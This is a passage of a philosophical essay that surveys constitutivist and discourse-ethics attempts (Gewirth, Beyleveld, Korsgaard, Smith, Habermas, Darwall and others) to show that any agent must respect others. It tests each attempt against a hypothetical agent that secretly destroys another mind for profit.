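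The theorem Fuenmayor and Benzmüller proved in 2018 is weaker than its label, "PGC", suggests. It establishes that each agent, from its own standpoint, has a right to its own freedom and well-being. Their revised *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2026) calls this the weak variant and also proves a strong one, on which every agent must accept that all agents have the right. The strong variant follows easily in their system because the premise about what is necessarily good already applies to every agent, so anyone who accepts it has agreed that other agents' necessary goods ought to be secure as well as their own.

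A valid proof is useful because it shows critics exactly what they could reject, but it leaves open whether its premises are true and whether an agent has to accept them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention A. Kornai's 2014 proposal to use Gewirth's principle to limit the impact of artificial general intelligence, and describe their work as a first step towards assessing such uses. The proof alone could not make a machine safe, since the machine would also have to accept the premises and act on the conclusion.

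### Beyleveld's argument for those who accept human rights

Beyleveld also defends the PGC without relying on the most disputed steps. He keeps the early part of the argument, which he considers the least controversial, where an agent accepts that it ought to defend its own freedom and well-being unless it is willing to lose them. He then adds the premise that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) proclaims and which many people and most governments already profess to accept.

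If Agnes accepts this, Beyleveld argues, she must give Brian's need for freedom and well-being the same importance as her own when deciding what she may do. She therefore ought to respect and protect his freedom and well-being unless he is willing to lose them, which amounts to granting him the generic rights. The same applies to every other human agent. She can avoid this conclusion only by denying that she is an agent or that human beings are equal in dignity and rights.

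The Declaration says that people are equal in their human rights but doesn't mention the conditions of agency. Beyleveld connects the two by arguing that it would be insincere to say that someone has a right to do something while denying them a right to the means of doing it. People can't exercise any right to act without some freedom and well-being, so whoever accepts such a right must accept rights to these as well.

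This is too strong if it requires others always to supply the means. You may have a right to travel to Rome, but I don't have to buy your ticket. But it is convincing as an objection to taking the means away, since I can't claim to respect your right to travel if I steal your passport. The secret damage is the extreme case, because it takes away the means of exercising any right to act.

Beyleveld says courts and legislatures must interpret human rights in line with the PGC. He understands generic rights according to the will theory, so their holders can waive them. This is also why, unlike Gewirth, he denies these rights to beings that are only partly agents. He applies this view to the case of Dianne Pretty, a British woman dying of motor neurone disease who wanted her husband to help her commit suicide. In 2002, the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life does not include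 a right to die, but that the ban on assisted suicide did engage her right to respect for her private life. Beyleveld agrees on both points, because death is not a condition of agency but choosing how to live is part of an agent's freedom. He thinks the court was arguably mistaken to let the ban stand.

Beyleveld accepts that arguments of this sort cannot show that the PGC binds every agent categorically, because they are mainly for people who already believe in impartial treatment. A government that has endorsed the Declaration could not consistently authorise the secret damage to a human mind, but an agent that has never accepted human rights can reject the added premise without contradicting itself. Even someone who accepts the whole Declaration might deny that it protects the victim in our case, since it is about human beings and the victim may not be human.

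## Korsgaard and Michael Smith: standards built into being an agent

An agent can escape Beyleveld's argument by denying that anyone has human rights. Korsgaard and Michael Smith look to the nature of agency for a premise that is harder to deny. A toaster that burns bread is a bad toaster, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Similarly, they argue, an agent that destroys another mind for profit falls short as an agent, whether or not it cares. They disagree about the standard. Korsgaard thinks an agent must unify itself as the author of its actions, while Smith thinks it must know the world and get what it wants.

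### From wanting something to valuing one's humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) asks what could justify morality's claims on us when they are hard to meet. The answer has to be one we could believe and still go on being moral. Bernard Mandeville suggested, with some irony, that politicians invented virtue to keep people obedient. That might explain how moral practices began, but few people who believed it would give up what they most wanted for virtue.

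Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf thought that only someone with power over us can oblige us. Korsgaard illustrates their view with a university department. The department can require its own students to take logic because it can refuse them a degree, but it can only advise other students to take it. She agrees that an obligation needs an authority behind it, but she thinks we have this authority over ourselves because we can reflect on our own actions.

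A person who wants a drink can notice the desire and ask whether to act on it. Korsgaard calls this ability to step back reflective distance. Once the person asks, the strength of the desire no longer settles whether to act, and she needs a reason. Korsgaard thinks we find reasons in our practical identities, the descriptions under which we value ourselves and find our lives worth living. On her view, a nurse has an obligation to stay after her shift because she could not walk away from a frightened patient and still think of herself as a good nurse.

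The nurse could ask why being a nurse should matter, and she could resign. She could question being a mother or a Catholic in the same way. But she can't give up every such identity, because nothing would then count for her as a reason, and a reflective being can't act without reasons. So she has a reason to keep some identity. This reason can't come from nursing or motherhood, since it would remain if she gave them up. Korsgaard says it comes from her humanity, that is, from her being a reflective animal that needs reasons to act and live. It is a reason for her only if she values herself as a human being, so she must value her humanity to act at all.

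Gewirth argued that an agent must value its freedom and well-being because its purposes depend on them. For Korsgaard, an agent must value itself, because its purposes matter only if it has the standing to decide what matters. So our agent must value its own rational nature, but this doesn't yet show that it must value the victim's.

### Must whatever gives value have value?

*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan 2025) discusses three critics of this argument. Andrea Sangiovanni accuses Korsgaard of confusing what valuing is with what makes things valuable. He argues that even if valuing something means endorsing it on reflection, it doesn't follow that reflective endorsement is valuable. Rae Langton makes a similar point with examples. Chicken manure can produce good roses, and we don't expect someone who paints things blue to be blue. Paul Guyer grants that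 a power to create values might stop the regress, but sees nothing in that power that would make an agent respect other people's ends, unless we have already built morality into our idea of a rational agent.

Korsgaard can do without the general principle that sources of value are valuable. She can say instead that the nurse, in acting on her own judgement of what is worth doing, treats that judgement as having authority. This is plausible, but it establishes less than Korsgaard wants. I can rely on a map to find my way without thinking the map has any value beyond its use. An agent might likewise rely on its own judgement, because it has no other, without regarding itself as valuable in its own right.

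Erkan illustrates another consequence with the case of a woman so depressed that she values nothing, including her own life. If value comes from acts of valuing, then nothing is good for her, and a world of such people would contain no value. This would be alarming if it meant that our agent could treat someone in despair however it liked. Korsgaard can answer that humanity is the capacity for rationality, which the woman still has. But then the capacity matters even when she doesn't value it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all value comes from valuing.

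Langton suggests a way to combine the two ideas. A person might have value in herself because she values herself, since the relation that produces the value would lie wholly within her. Erkan adopts this and adds a social element. Agents who recognise the same reasons in similar situations come to share values, and those values are objective for them. On this account, we arrive at the value of autonomy through relationships in which people hold one another responsible. This seems right as a description of how a community comes to have common values, but it is less useful against an agent that takes no part in those relationships. Erkan also concedes that the abilities we use to govern our actions must have an authority they get from nothing else, which is close to what Korsgaard was trying to prove.

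### Cohen's Mafioso

If practical identities create obligations, bad ones should create them too. G. A. Cohen raised this problem in a commentary published with Korsgaard's lectures in 1996. He imagined an idealised Mafioso who cares nothing for the golden rule and lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous, he is tempted not to, but he steels himself and does it, much as a decent person might keep a difficult promise despite being tempted to break it. He could not have backed out and still respected himself. By Korsgaard's account, he seems to have had an obligation to do it. Cohen concluded that she had explained what it is like to feel bound by something, whether or not it is moral.

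Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, but says he has a deeper one to give up the role. Reflection has its own rule, which is to keep going until we reach an answer that leaves nothing further to ask, and the Mafioso stopped too soon. If he had asked why his honour matters, he would have come to the value of his own humanity, and Korsgaard thinks he would then have had to value the humanity of the people he terrorises.

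Korsgaard's reply depends on that last step. A Mafioso who could value his own humanity without valuing anyone else's could reflect indefinitely and still return to crime. The same is true of our agent, which doesn't even have a code to question. Her reply also implies that the Mafioso has a genuine obligation to do something hideous, though another obligation outweighs it. Many people will find it more natural to say that he was never obliged to do it, however committed he was to his code.

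### The argument against particularistic willing

Cohen also objected that anyone who makes a law for herself can repeal it. If I resolve to get up at six, and at six decide to stay in bed, it is unclear whether I have broken my law or amended it.

Korsgaard holds that willing an end commits us beyond the present moment. Someone who decides to pursue an end but lets every temptation overturn the decision has not willed anything, just as a man who promises to be faithful until he is attracted to someone else has not promised anything. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she develops this into an argument against "particularistic willing", which would be choosing to act on a desire this once, with no implication for any other occasion.

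*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, sets out the argument. Suppose you want to finish some work tonight but also want to go to a party. If the stronger desire simply wins, you are a spectator, and what follows is not your doing. For the choice to be yours, you have to identify with a principle, distinct from both desires, for choosing between them. A principle such as "work first when there is a deadline" also applies on other evenings. Someone who identified only with each desire as it came would not be an agent, but what Korsgaard calls "a mere heap" of impulses.

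The notice borrows Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who decides, after weighing the reasons, to give up her child for adoption. When she has to sign the papers, she finds she can't, and keeps the child. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She wants to act on this desire, for this child, and need not think that she or anyone else should do the same in a similar case. It would be strange to say that she did not act.

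Korsgaard replies to such cases that the thought "I am the one who acts on this desire" is empty. Without a general description of the desire, "this" can only mean the one I am acting on now, so I am saying only that I am acting on the desire I am acting on. But the mother can describe her desire in general terms and still want only the particular thing. Likewise, a small child can know that his blanket is a blanket and still refuse another one just like it. It is also unclear why a principle should be any more mine than a desire, since I can step back from my principles too.

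These objections are serious, but they don't help our agent much. It acts consistently over time and would damage another mind tomorrow for the same profit, so it can accept that an agent needs principles. Korsgaard herself separates this requirement, which she calls the categorical imperative, from the moral law, which allows only principles that all rational beings could act on together in a workable system of cooperation. An agent that damages minds whenever it profits from doing so can satisfy the categorical imperative while breaking the moral law.

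### How can anyone act badly?

Korsgaard thinks that action unifies an agent. If Canada's foreign minister demands that Iran stop its nuclear programme, Canada has demanded it, but a Canadian commentator who demands the same speaks only as an individual. Likewise, a movement is my action, and not just the work of some force inside me, when it comes from me as a whole. She argues that the principles of practical reason are what organise a person into such a whole, so anyone trying to act is trying to follow them.

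This creates the bad-action problem, because breaking the principles would seem to mean not acting, just as moving a rook diagonally means not playing chess. Korsgaard answers with a comparison to houses. A house exists to give shelter, so a builder whose roof leaks has failed by the standards of housebuilding, but he has still built a house. We stop calling it a house only when it gives no shelter at all. Bad action is likewise defective but still action.

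For this to work, an agent must be able to meet the standard to a greater or lesser degree. According to the notice, the argument against particularistic willing doesn't allow for degrees, since you either choose on a principle or you don't. An agent can, however, be more or less unified. Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a bookshop after seeing an interesting title in the window, but before he finds the book he meets a friend and follows him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache. He goes home without having had a beer, in too much pain to study. Jeremy has a reason for each thing he does, but he is barely in charge of his evening.

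The reply in the notice is that we need a further argument. The earlier one showed at most that an agent needs some principle, and Korsgaard has to show that it needs the principle that unifies it best. It is also doubtful that wrongdoing and disunity go together. Jeremy is badly disorganised but harms nobody, while our agent does wrong by carrying out a careful plan. Korsgaard, following Plato, says that a tyrannical person can look unified when one obsession controls everything else in him. That may be true of some people who do great harm, but it needn't be true of our agent, which would drop its plan tomorrow if the price fell.

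Other constitutivists have a simpler answer to the bad-action problem. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, they hold that something counts as an action because it is subject to the standards of action, not because it meets them. Those standards may apply because the action has a certain aim or function. A heart that pumps weakly is still a heart, because pumping is what hearts are for. This account allows for bad action without a scale of unity. Constitutivists must still show that an agent whose function is, say, to get what it wants has failed in that function by ruining somebody else's mind.

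### Smith's ideal agent

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Michael Smith (2013) attempts this, starting from a picture of action that Hume would accept, in which an action comes from a final desire (a desire for something for its own sake) and a belief about how to get it. Hume denied that reason could correct final desires, and said that it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. Smith considers a man who tortures a baby for fun, knows exactly what he is doing and wants nothing more than fun. If Hume is right, the man may be perfectly rational, and might be open to rational criticism if he stopped.

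Smith borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A good burglar steals reliably without getting caught, but there is no such thing as a good smudge. On the Humean picture, an agent is something that can know the world it lives in and realise its final desires there. An ideal agent therefore has both capacities fully and exercises them in a wide range of circumstances. Smith then says that an outcome is good relative to you if an ideal version of you would want it for its own sake, and that you have reason to want what is good in this sense. If the ideal versions of all agents shared some desire, everyone would have reason to want the same thing, whatever they want now.

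So far, this does not rule out torture, since the torturer's ideal version might just be better informed and more efficient. Smith's next step depends on an unusual kind of desire. Suppose Ana wants, for its own sake, to believe that her brother is alive. An ideal Ana reliably realises her desires, so she will believe that he is alive even if he is dead. But she also reliably knows the world, so she will believe it only if it is true. If he is dead, she cannot do both. Hume allows an ideal agent to want anything, and an ideal agent has to do well across all these possibilities, so the conflict matters even though few people have desires like Ana's.

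A Humean could drop one of the capacities, but an agent that can't get what it wants isn't ideal, and one that doesn't know the world won't get what it wants for long. Smith thinks it would be better to grade the two capacities separately and accept that an ideal agent is divided, doing better in one respect only by doing worse in the other. But he thinks we should accept this only if nothing could make the agent more coherent. Suppose Ana also has a desire not to interfere with her own ability to know the world, and it overrides her desire to believe that her brother survived. She then follows the evidence, and the conflict disappears. Smith can think of nothing else that would remove the conflict as effectively, so he concludes that this desire is part of what makes an agent ideal.

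Smith applies the same reasoning to the future. Someone who plans to deceive herself next year is no more ideal than someone who deceives herself today, so an ideal agent also wants to keep its capacity to think and not to interfere with its later thinking. The capacity to realise desires needs the same protection. Smith imagines someone who wants something to happen later, even if he no longer wants it by then, and who lays traps for his future self in case he changes his mind. Smith also argues that it would be arbitrary for the ideal agent to care only about its own capacities. It will want not to interfere with anyone's exercise of these capacities, and to do what it can to ensure that others have them. Since all ideal agents share these desires, every agent has a reason to help and not to interfere.

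Ana's mind would also be free of conflict if her wish to believe in her brother always overrode her interest in the truth, so avoiding conflict doesn't by itself explain why the wish should be the one to give way. Smith can reply that knowledge serves almost every other desire she has, so putting it first does less damage overall. But this supports giving knowledge priority only in most cases. It doesn't show that an agent who made one exception, for a comforting belief that affected nothing else, would be less coherent.

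If the argument works, it covers a lot of ordinary morality. A young man who agrees to meet a friend at the cinema and then stays home because he doesn't feel like going has given her a false belief about the evening and kept her from spending it as she wanted. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and that nobody outside the family deserves trust has damaged her ability to know the world and to make her way in it. The secret damage permanently destroys these abilities in its victim. Smith's argument doesn't require our agent to feel anything for the victim, because the relevant desires are those of its ideal version. He would hold the agent responsible if it had the capacity to follow arguments like his and failed to use it, and would excuse the agent if it lacked that capacity.

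### Bukoski's critique

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith’s Constitutivism*, argues that Smith uses the word "ideal" in two senses. Kathryn Lindeman sets out this objection and replies to it in *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources*. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Smith tied our reasons to what we would want if we were fully rational, and so in the best position to judge what is desirable. In his later argument, an ideal agent is an excellent specimen of its kind. An agent could be ideal in one sense but not the other. An ideal burglar might want quieter shoes, but this gives nobody a reason to burgle, so Smith needs to explain why an ideal agent's desires would give anyone reasons.

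Lindeman answers that Smith needs only the desires that make an agent excellent to give us reasons, not every desire an excellent agent has. Without the desire not to interfere with her own thinking, Ana could deceive herself about what is worth wanting, and she would get it right only by luck. A fully rational agent doesn't depend on luck for this, so a fully rational Ana would have that desire too. This argument is convincing about Ana's own mind but less clearly so about the minds of others, because an agent could go on judging what is desirable perfectly well after destroying a stranger's ability to judge anything. To extend the argument to the stranger, Lindeman appeals to the possibility that any agent will one day depend on any other.

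Bukoski also objects to Smith's assumption that an ideal agent keeps itself ideal for as long as it can. Many good things do not last: a good missile destroys itself when it reaches its target, and we don't think it would have been better if it had survived. Bukoski suspects that Smith has chosen the account of agency from which morality is easiest to derive.

Lindeman replies that a missile's guidance system only has to last until the missile hits its target, whereas an agent's work is never finished in this way. Telling a joke is complete at the punchline, but spending time with friends is never complete, even though it eventually stops. She thinks realising our final desires is like spending time with friends. We care for our families and look after our health without trying to get these things over with. Because an agent's capacities are always in use, a good agent maintains them.

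This is an ingenious defence of self-maintenance, but Lindeman adds in a note that an agent's capacities may still bring about their own destruction, since ceasing to exist is not a way of becoming worse. This is a problem for our case, because if destroying its own agency doesn't make an agent worse, it is hard to see how concern for good agency alone forbids destroying someone else's. Smith's own version avoids the problem by including a desire that the capacities continue to exist, but it then needs support other than Lindeman's.

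Bukoski also doubts that Smith can treat other people like an agent's own future self without assuming the impartiality he wants to prove, and finds the resulting morality implausibly different from ordinary morality. Lindeman defends Smith against the first objection but does not address the second, and she is not convinced that his project succeeds. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that his 1994 account of how reason can criticise basic desires was wrong, and that the nature of agency offers a more promising one. He therefore has less need to reconcile the two senses of "ideal", but his argument depends more on his account of agency.

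### When helping means interfering

Smith's two requirements can conflict. If a friend is about to take a drug that will damage her mind, I can protect her capacity to think only by interfering with her choice. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, accepts Smith's theory for the sake of argument and asks which requirement should take priority.

Davis begins with a case of Smith's in which a patient has a degenerative disease that will progress more slowly if she falsely believes she is recovering. A pill would give her this belief. An ideal patient could reasonably take the pill or refuse it, depending on how much knowledge and success each choice would bring her over time. Whatever she decides, another ideal agent who wants to support her capacities has no reason to overrule her, because she has already taken the relevant considerations into account.

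Real people are less coherent than this. Davis imagines a drug user whose decision to take the drug fits badly with his wish to study a technical subject and set an example to his younger siblings. Davis thinks the decision still deserves some weight, because it is now part of the man's outlook and he will start to make other plans around it. So we should normally defer to people's choices, but we have less reason to do so when a choice clashes with almost everything else the person wants. We have much more reason to defer when someone picks an unsuitable career and then trains for it, moves house for it and comes to love it.

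Davis also defends a bolder claim, that we must never interfere but need only sometimes help. An agent can leave everyone alone at once by doing nothing, but it can't help everyone at once, and trying would leave it no time for its other desires or its own capacities. A requirement always to help would therefore bring back the incoherence that Smith's added desires were meant to remove. Davis thinks this may explain why we usually regard duties not to harm as stricter than duties to help.

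The explanation is attractive, but doing nothing can sometimes interfere with other people. The young man who stayed at home did nothing, yet Smith says that he interfered with his friend's evening. An agent that has made promises to several people may be unable to keep them all. Not interfering is easy only for someone who has not yet given others anything to rely on. That includes our agent, which has no prior dealings with its victim and can respect the victim's mind just by leaving it alone. On Davis's bolder view, the agent couldn't justify damaging that mind by saying that the profit would restore two others.

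### Velleman's weaker claim

David Velleman thinks agency gives morality weaker support. In *How We Get Along* (2009) he describes his view as "kinda Kantian". He thinks that agents aim to make sense of themselves, and compares them to improvising actors who play themselves, doing what they would find intelligible in someone with their character and circumstances. Other people are trying to make sense of us too, and this is easier for everyone if we develop common ways of doing things and can explain ourselves openly. This creates what the International Encyclopedia of Ethics calls "pro-moral pressures", which push us towards a moral way of life but don't make any particular wrong irrational.

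This claim is much easier to believe than Korsgaard's or Smith's. It fits the tendency of human societies to develop rules against violence and deceit, and the fact that people can be cruel and still make sense to themselves. It also avoids the bad-action problem, because an agent can resist a pressure and still act. Our agent would feel some of this pressure, since it has to hide what it did and can never explain where the money came from. But it may find its own conduct entirely intelligible, because it wanted a profit and saw a safe way to get it. Velleman can say that such an agent has made itself harder for others to understand, but not that being an agent required it to act differently.

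## Fichte, Habermas and Darwall: obligations built into dealings between agents

Korsgaard and Smith begin with a single agent and then have to bring in other people, whereas J. G. Fichte, G. W. F. Hegel, Jürgen Habermas and Stephen Darwall begin with agents calling on each other, arguing or making demands. Perhaps nobody can do these things without already granting other agents some standing. If so, an agent owes them something whether or not it cares about them. The secret damage case is a hard test for this idea because the agent never deals with its victim.

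### Fichte's summons and Hegel's struggle

In *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796–97), Fichte asks how anyone becomes aware of being free. To be aware of acting, I need to be aware of some object I am acting on. But he thinks I am aware of objects only as limits on my activity, so I must already be aware of my activity to be aware of them. Each kind of awareness presupposes the other, so it is hard to see how either could begin.

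Fichte's solution is a "summons", another free being's call to act. Suppose a father holds out two apples to his small daughter and asks which one she would like. She can point, refuse or ignore him, and whatever she does will be her own response. By understanding the question, she discovers that she is someone who can decide. A push would not teach her this, because it would leave her nothing to decide. The father must be free too, since only a being that understands freedom could offer someone a choice. He also limits his own freedom by asking her instead of pressing an apple into her hand. Fichte concludes that others teach us that we are free by treating us as free, and he arrives at a rule of right: "limit your freedom so that others alongside you can also be free".

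Darwall (2014, *Grazer Philosophische Studien, Volume 90*) prefers Fichte's account of rights to Kant's. Kant equates having a right against someone with being entitled to coerce them, whereas Fichte thinks others properly acknowledge a right by freely complying with it.

If Fichte is right, the agent knows it is free only because someone once summoned it. But that person was not its victim, so the agent seems at most to owe something to whoever brought it up. Fichte himself doesn't claim that the summons creates a moral duty to everyone. He says his theory of right contains no moral obligation, and he derives people's rights against each other from their free decision to live together in a community. An agent that has made no such decision about its victim can break Fichte's rule without contradicting anything it has accepted.

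Hegel claims in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that self-consciousness exists only through recognition by another self-consciousness, and that the recognition must be mutual. He imagines two beings who fight because each wants recognition without giving it. If one kills the other, the survivor has nobody left to recognise him. If one surrenders and becomes a bondsman, the master is recognised only by someone whose opinion he doesn't respect, so the recognition is worth little to him. The secret damage is like the killing in that it destroys a mind that might have recognised the agent, but the agent never wanted recognition from this mind and has taken care that it notices nothing.

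### Samuel's social theory of agency

Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, uses Fichte and Hegel to explain why morality binds us. He thinks one mistake is to make moral facts so remote that we might be indifferent to them or never discover them. Korsgaard avoids this by finding the source of morality in the agent's own will, but she risks turning my duties to you into duties to myself that happen to concern you. If I promise myself to smile at strangers and am too grumpy to smile at you, I have let myself down, but I haven't broken a promise to you. Samuel suspects that reflecting on oneself can never produce a duty owed to someone else, so he includes other people in his account of agency from the start.

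Samuel agrees with Korsgaard that agents have reflective distance from their inclinations, but disagrees about how they acquire it. Suppose I see you handling an unfamiliar object with reverence. If I consider you a good judge of what is holy, I will be inclined to treat the object as holy too. If I later decide that you were mistaken, I can dismiss you as I would a faulty instrument, without questioning my own judgement. I have to question it only if I see you as judging me too. Samuel thinks that this kind of resistance from others is what first gives us some distance from our inclinations.

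Samuel thinks that agency also requires this recognition to be shared. A man might spot a friend across a park while she sees him reflected in a restaurant window, with neither knowing that the other has noticed. Each has recognised the other, but the recognition is not shared. When two friends watch a sunset together, their sharing it is part of the experience for each of them. To be an agent is therefore to understand oneself as one agent among others, who all have some authority over what counts as a reason.

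Samuel's argument depends mostly on the claim about distance, which he does not defend himself. He describes what the theory could do for ethics and refers to other writers for arguments that it is true. A critic might say that a child who ate too many sweets yesterday can distrust today's craving without anyone else's judgement. Samuel could answer that she learned to think this way from people who asked her for reasons. That is a plausible account of how children develop, but it does not show that there is no other way to do it.

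Even if the theory is true, it doesn't directly establish what anyone should do. Samuel considers deriving a duty of respect directly from mutual recognition, but he doubts that such an abstract idea can yield definite duties. He suggests that recognition develops into particular ways of living together, as a general capacity for language develops into speaking English or Spanish. In a courtroom, for instance, the judge decides who may speak but may not decide what the law is. A passer-by who takes the stand and describes what he saw is not giving testimony, because nobody called him as a witness. Friends, colleagues and citizens also have duties that come from their roles and from other people's recognition of them in those roles.

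The most general of these roles is that of a person. In modern liberal societies, Samuel says, persons owe each other a basic standard of conduct that we recognise as morality. He regards this as a historical achievement that does not follow from agency itself, and thinks a society could coherently consist entirely of relationships such as parent and child or subject and ruler. In such a society, someone who lost every role would no longer be anyone in particular.

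If our agent's society counts the victim as a person, Samuel can tell the agent that it is violating a duty that members of that society have to persons. But he can't say that being an agent requires it to leave the victim alone. In a note he accepts that people need recognition to become agents, but says they don't need it at every moment to remain agents. Our agent could therefore have learned how to reflect while among other people, and now use that ability against a mind it has never met. Recognising the victim might not stop the agent either. Samuel mentions early American Jesuits who baptised the people they enslaved, and so recognised them as human while doing them a great injustice.

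### What people accept when they argue

Karl-Otto Apel and Habermas look for obligations in a more specific activity, argument. Suppose a committee announces, "We convinced ourselves that the rule was fair by keeping everyone it harms out of the room." The committee may have reached agreement, but it can hardly claim to have found out that the rule is fair.

In his essay *Discourse Ethics* (1983), Habermas says that everyone who argues seriously must assume certain rules, which he takes from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Anyone who can speak and act may take part. Anyone may make or question a claim, or express their attitudes, wishes and needs. Nobody may use force or pressure to stop them. Few real discussions meet this standard, but people who argue must suppose that theirs comes close enough. If they learned that only threats had kept someone from raising an objection, they could no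 longer treat their conclusion as justified.

Someone who argues against these rules commits what Apel and Habermas call a performative contradiction, which means saying something that conflicts with what one must assume in order to say it. For example, anyone who asserts "I do not exist" must exist. Apel thought that this gave ethics an ultimate justification, because nobody could dispute the rules of argument without relying on them. Habermas is more cautious and regards his list as an attempt to put into words what competent speakers already know how to do. He thinks it could be mistaken, just as a linguist's account of a grammar could be.

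Habermas gets from these rules of argument to morality by combining them with an idea of what it means to justify a norm of action. His resulting principle of universalisation says that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance is likely to have for each person's interests. This principle is a test for norms, whereas Gewirth's universalisation is a step from one agent's claim to every agent's. Kant's agent can apply the categorical imperative alone, but Habermas wants those affected to discuss the norm, because people are poor judges of each other's interests. A norm that allowed agents to destroy other minds for profit would fail the test, since its victims could not freely accept it.

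One objection is that rules for arguing may bind people only while they argue, as the rules of chess bind only those who are playing. Habermas raised this objection himself, partly against Apel, and intended his own principle to avoid it. The principle is a test of which norms we can justify, and those norms apply outside discussions even though we justify them in discussions.

This helps, but admitting that a norm is justified does not yet commit an agent to obeying it. Our agent could debate fairly all morning, agree that nobody can defend destroying minds for profit, and do so that afternoon. It would be a hypocrite, but it would not contradict any assumption of the debate, because the debate is over. Albrecht Wellmer identified the underlying problem in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986). The duties we take on by arguing concern arguments, no matter who makes them, but moral duties concern people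 regardless of how well they argue. A robber may have to accept his victim's argument about property, but he needs a further reason to give back the wallet. Habermas himself later wrote, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), that the "must" in these unavoidable assumptions is not the "must" of a rule telling people how to act.

An agent might refuse to argue at all. Habermas replies that a sceptic can leave a philosophical discussion but not everyday communication, where people constantly make claims and answer for them. He thinks that trying to give up such communication altogether could end only in suicide or serious mental illness. This may well be true of human beings, but our agent doesn't need to give it up altogether, because it can talk to everyone except its victim.

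Apel's better reply is that even solitary thinking is a conversation with imagined critics. The agent has to consider objections to its plan, for example that someone might notice or that the profit might be smaller than it hopes. If it takes these objections seriously no matter who raises them, it has no good reason to ignore the victim's. However, the agent is asking whether its plan will work, and the victim objects that the plan is wrong. Only an agent that wants to justify its plan to others needs to answer that objection.

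### Whose foot is it?

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, summarises the theory of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) with an example. Someone is standing on your foot. If you get him to see that you are in pain and to want the pain to stop, he has the same reason to move as anyone else who could help. A whimper might be enough to make him see it. If you instead demand that he get off, you give him a different kind of reason, which he can accept only if he also accepts that you have the authority to make the demand. If he ignores the demand, he is answerable to you. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, because it depends on what one person may claim from another.

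Being answerable to someone involves more than following a strict rule. Darwall imagines a man who thinks that avoiding other people's feet is the weightiest reason there could be. He never steps on anyone, but he denies that anyone is entitled to demand this of him. In Darwall's view, the man respects the rule but not the people. He also can't consistently believe that he has a moral obligation to keep off their feet, because a moral obligation is something that others have the authority to hold us to. Logic also requires me not to believe contradictory things, but you normally have no standing to insist that I comply.

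Darwall defines authority, valid demands, responsibility to someone and second-personal reasons in terms of one another. He argues that premises without any of these ideas can never entail a conclusion that contains one. If he is right, this would explain why Gewirth had so much trouble getting from "I must have freedom and well-being" to "other people ought not to take them from me", since a claim about what I need, however urgently, includes nothing about my authority over you. The drawback is that Darwall has to begin with people who already make demands on each other.

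Darwall gets to morality by asking what people's demands on each other presuppose. *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (Korsgaard 2007), a commentary on his book in *Ethics*, explains the argument with a military order. A robber who shouts "Hand it over!" needs only to frighten his victim, but an officer who gives a soldier an order expects him to see it as a reason and obey it freely. She must therefore suppose that he can understand her authority and hold himself to what it requires, and that there is a point of view from which they can both see that her rank gives him a reason to obey. They share this point of view as free and rational people, not as officer and soldier. So she is committed to regarding him as an equal in this respect, and she can reasonably order him to do only what is consistent with his dignity.

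### Korsgaard's objections

Korsgaard calls the idea of a second-personal reason a genuine advance because it explains what it is to owe something to someone, but she doubts that it can be the foundation of morality. Suppose the officer and the soldier both believe that rank alone warrants obedience. The officer gives orders, the soldier holds himself to them, and neither thinks about equality. If people can make all their non-moral demands this way, making demands doesn't commit them to morality. Darwall can reply that the soldier must still obey freely, but a soldier who believes in rank can do that, unless obeying freely already requires the autonomy that Kant associates with morality.

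Her other objection, which is more important for our case, concerns someone who never holds herself or anyone else responsible for meeting demands and feels no resentment when people ignore them. Darwall concedes that living like this is coherent. He thinks it would be psychologically very hard, and points out that even Stalin felt resentment and tried to justify himself. He also says that such a person would fail to see reasons she has, because people's dignity doesn't depend on anyone's acknowledging it. Korsgaard replies that if this person has no reason to start making demands, she may never find out about these reasons.

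Korsgaard thinks that we can't avoid the second-person standpoint because we already occupy it towards ourselves. Whenever I ask whether to act on a desire, I give myself an instruction and am answerable to myself for following it. This is the "second person within" of her title. Our agent would find this inner standpoint much harder to escape, since it has to keep itself to its plan. But Korsgaard admits that this shows only that I owe it to myself to treat you in a certain way. To show that I owe it to you, she also needs Darwall's second-personal reasons, which our agent says it can do without.

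Darwall (2007) answered in the same issue, in *Reply to Korsgaard, Wallace, and Watson*. He says in one passage that moral reasoning must follow a formal principle like the categorical imperative to lead to conclusions we can be responsible for reaching. The idea seems to be that we can't fairly blame people for doing wrong unless they could have worked out for themselves that it was wrong. Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, quotes the passage and asks how Darwall's view still differs from Korsgaard's. If the categorical imperative determines what an agent should do, the agent can apply it alone, and other people's demands matter only afterwards, when they hold the agent responsible. The passage also does little to answer Korsgaard's objection, because it starts from the practice of holding people responsible, and she was asking about someone who takes no part in it.

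### Can there be a wrong without a demand?

R. Jay Wallace objected in the same issue that one person can wrong another without disregarding any demand. In *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, Stern (2014) reports Darwall's later reply that a wronged person has a special ground for complaint, and that a legitimate complaint implies the authority to demand better treatment.

Stern thinks this may get the order of explanation wrong. He adds to Darwall's example a bystander who sees that the man is causing great pain and could easily make him stop. If the bystander walks on for no good reason, he wrongs the person in pain. Perhaps that person is entitled to demand his help, but only because it would be wrong of the bystander to walk on. If the bystander helps for that reason, without thinking about anyone's demands, he has surely done what he was obliged to do. Stern's point applies to the secret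 damage too. It would be odd to say that destroying a mind is wrong because the mind could demand that the agent stop, since the mind's grounds for that demand would be what the agent is about to do to it.

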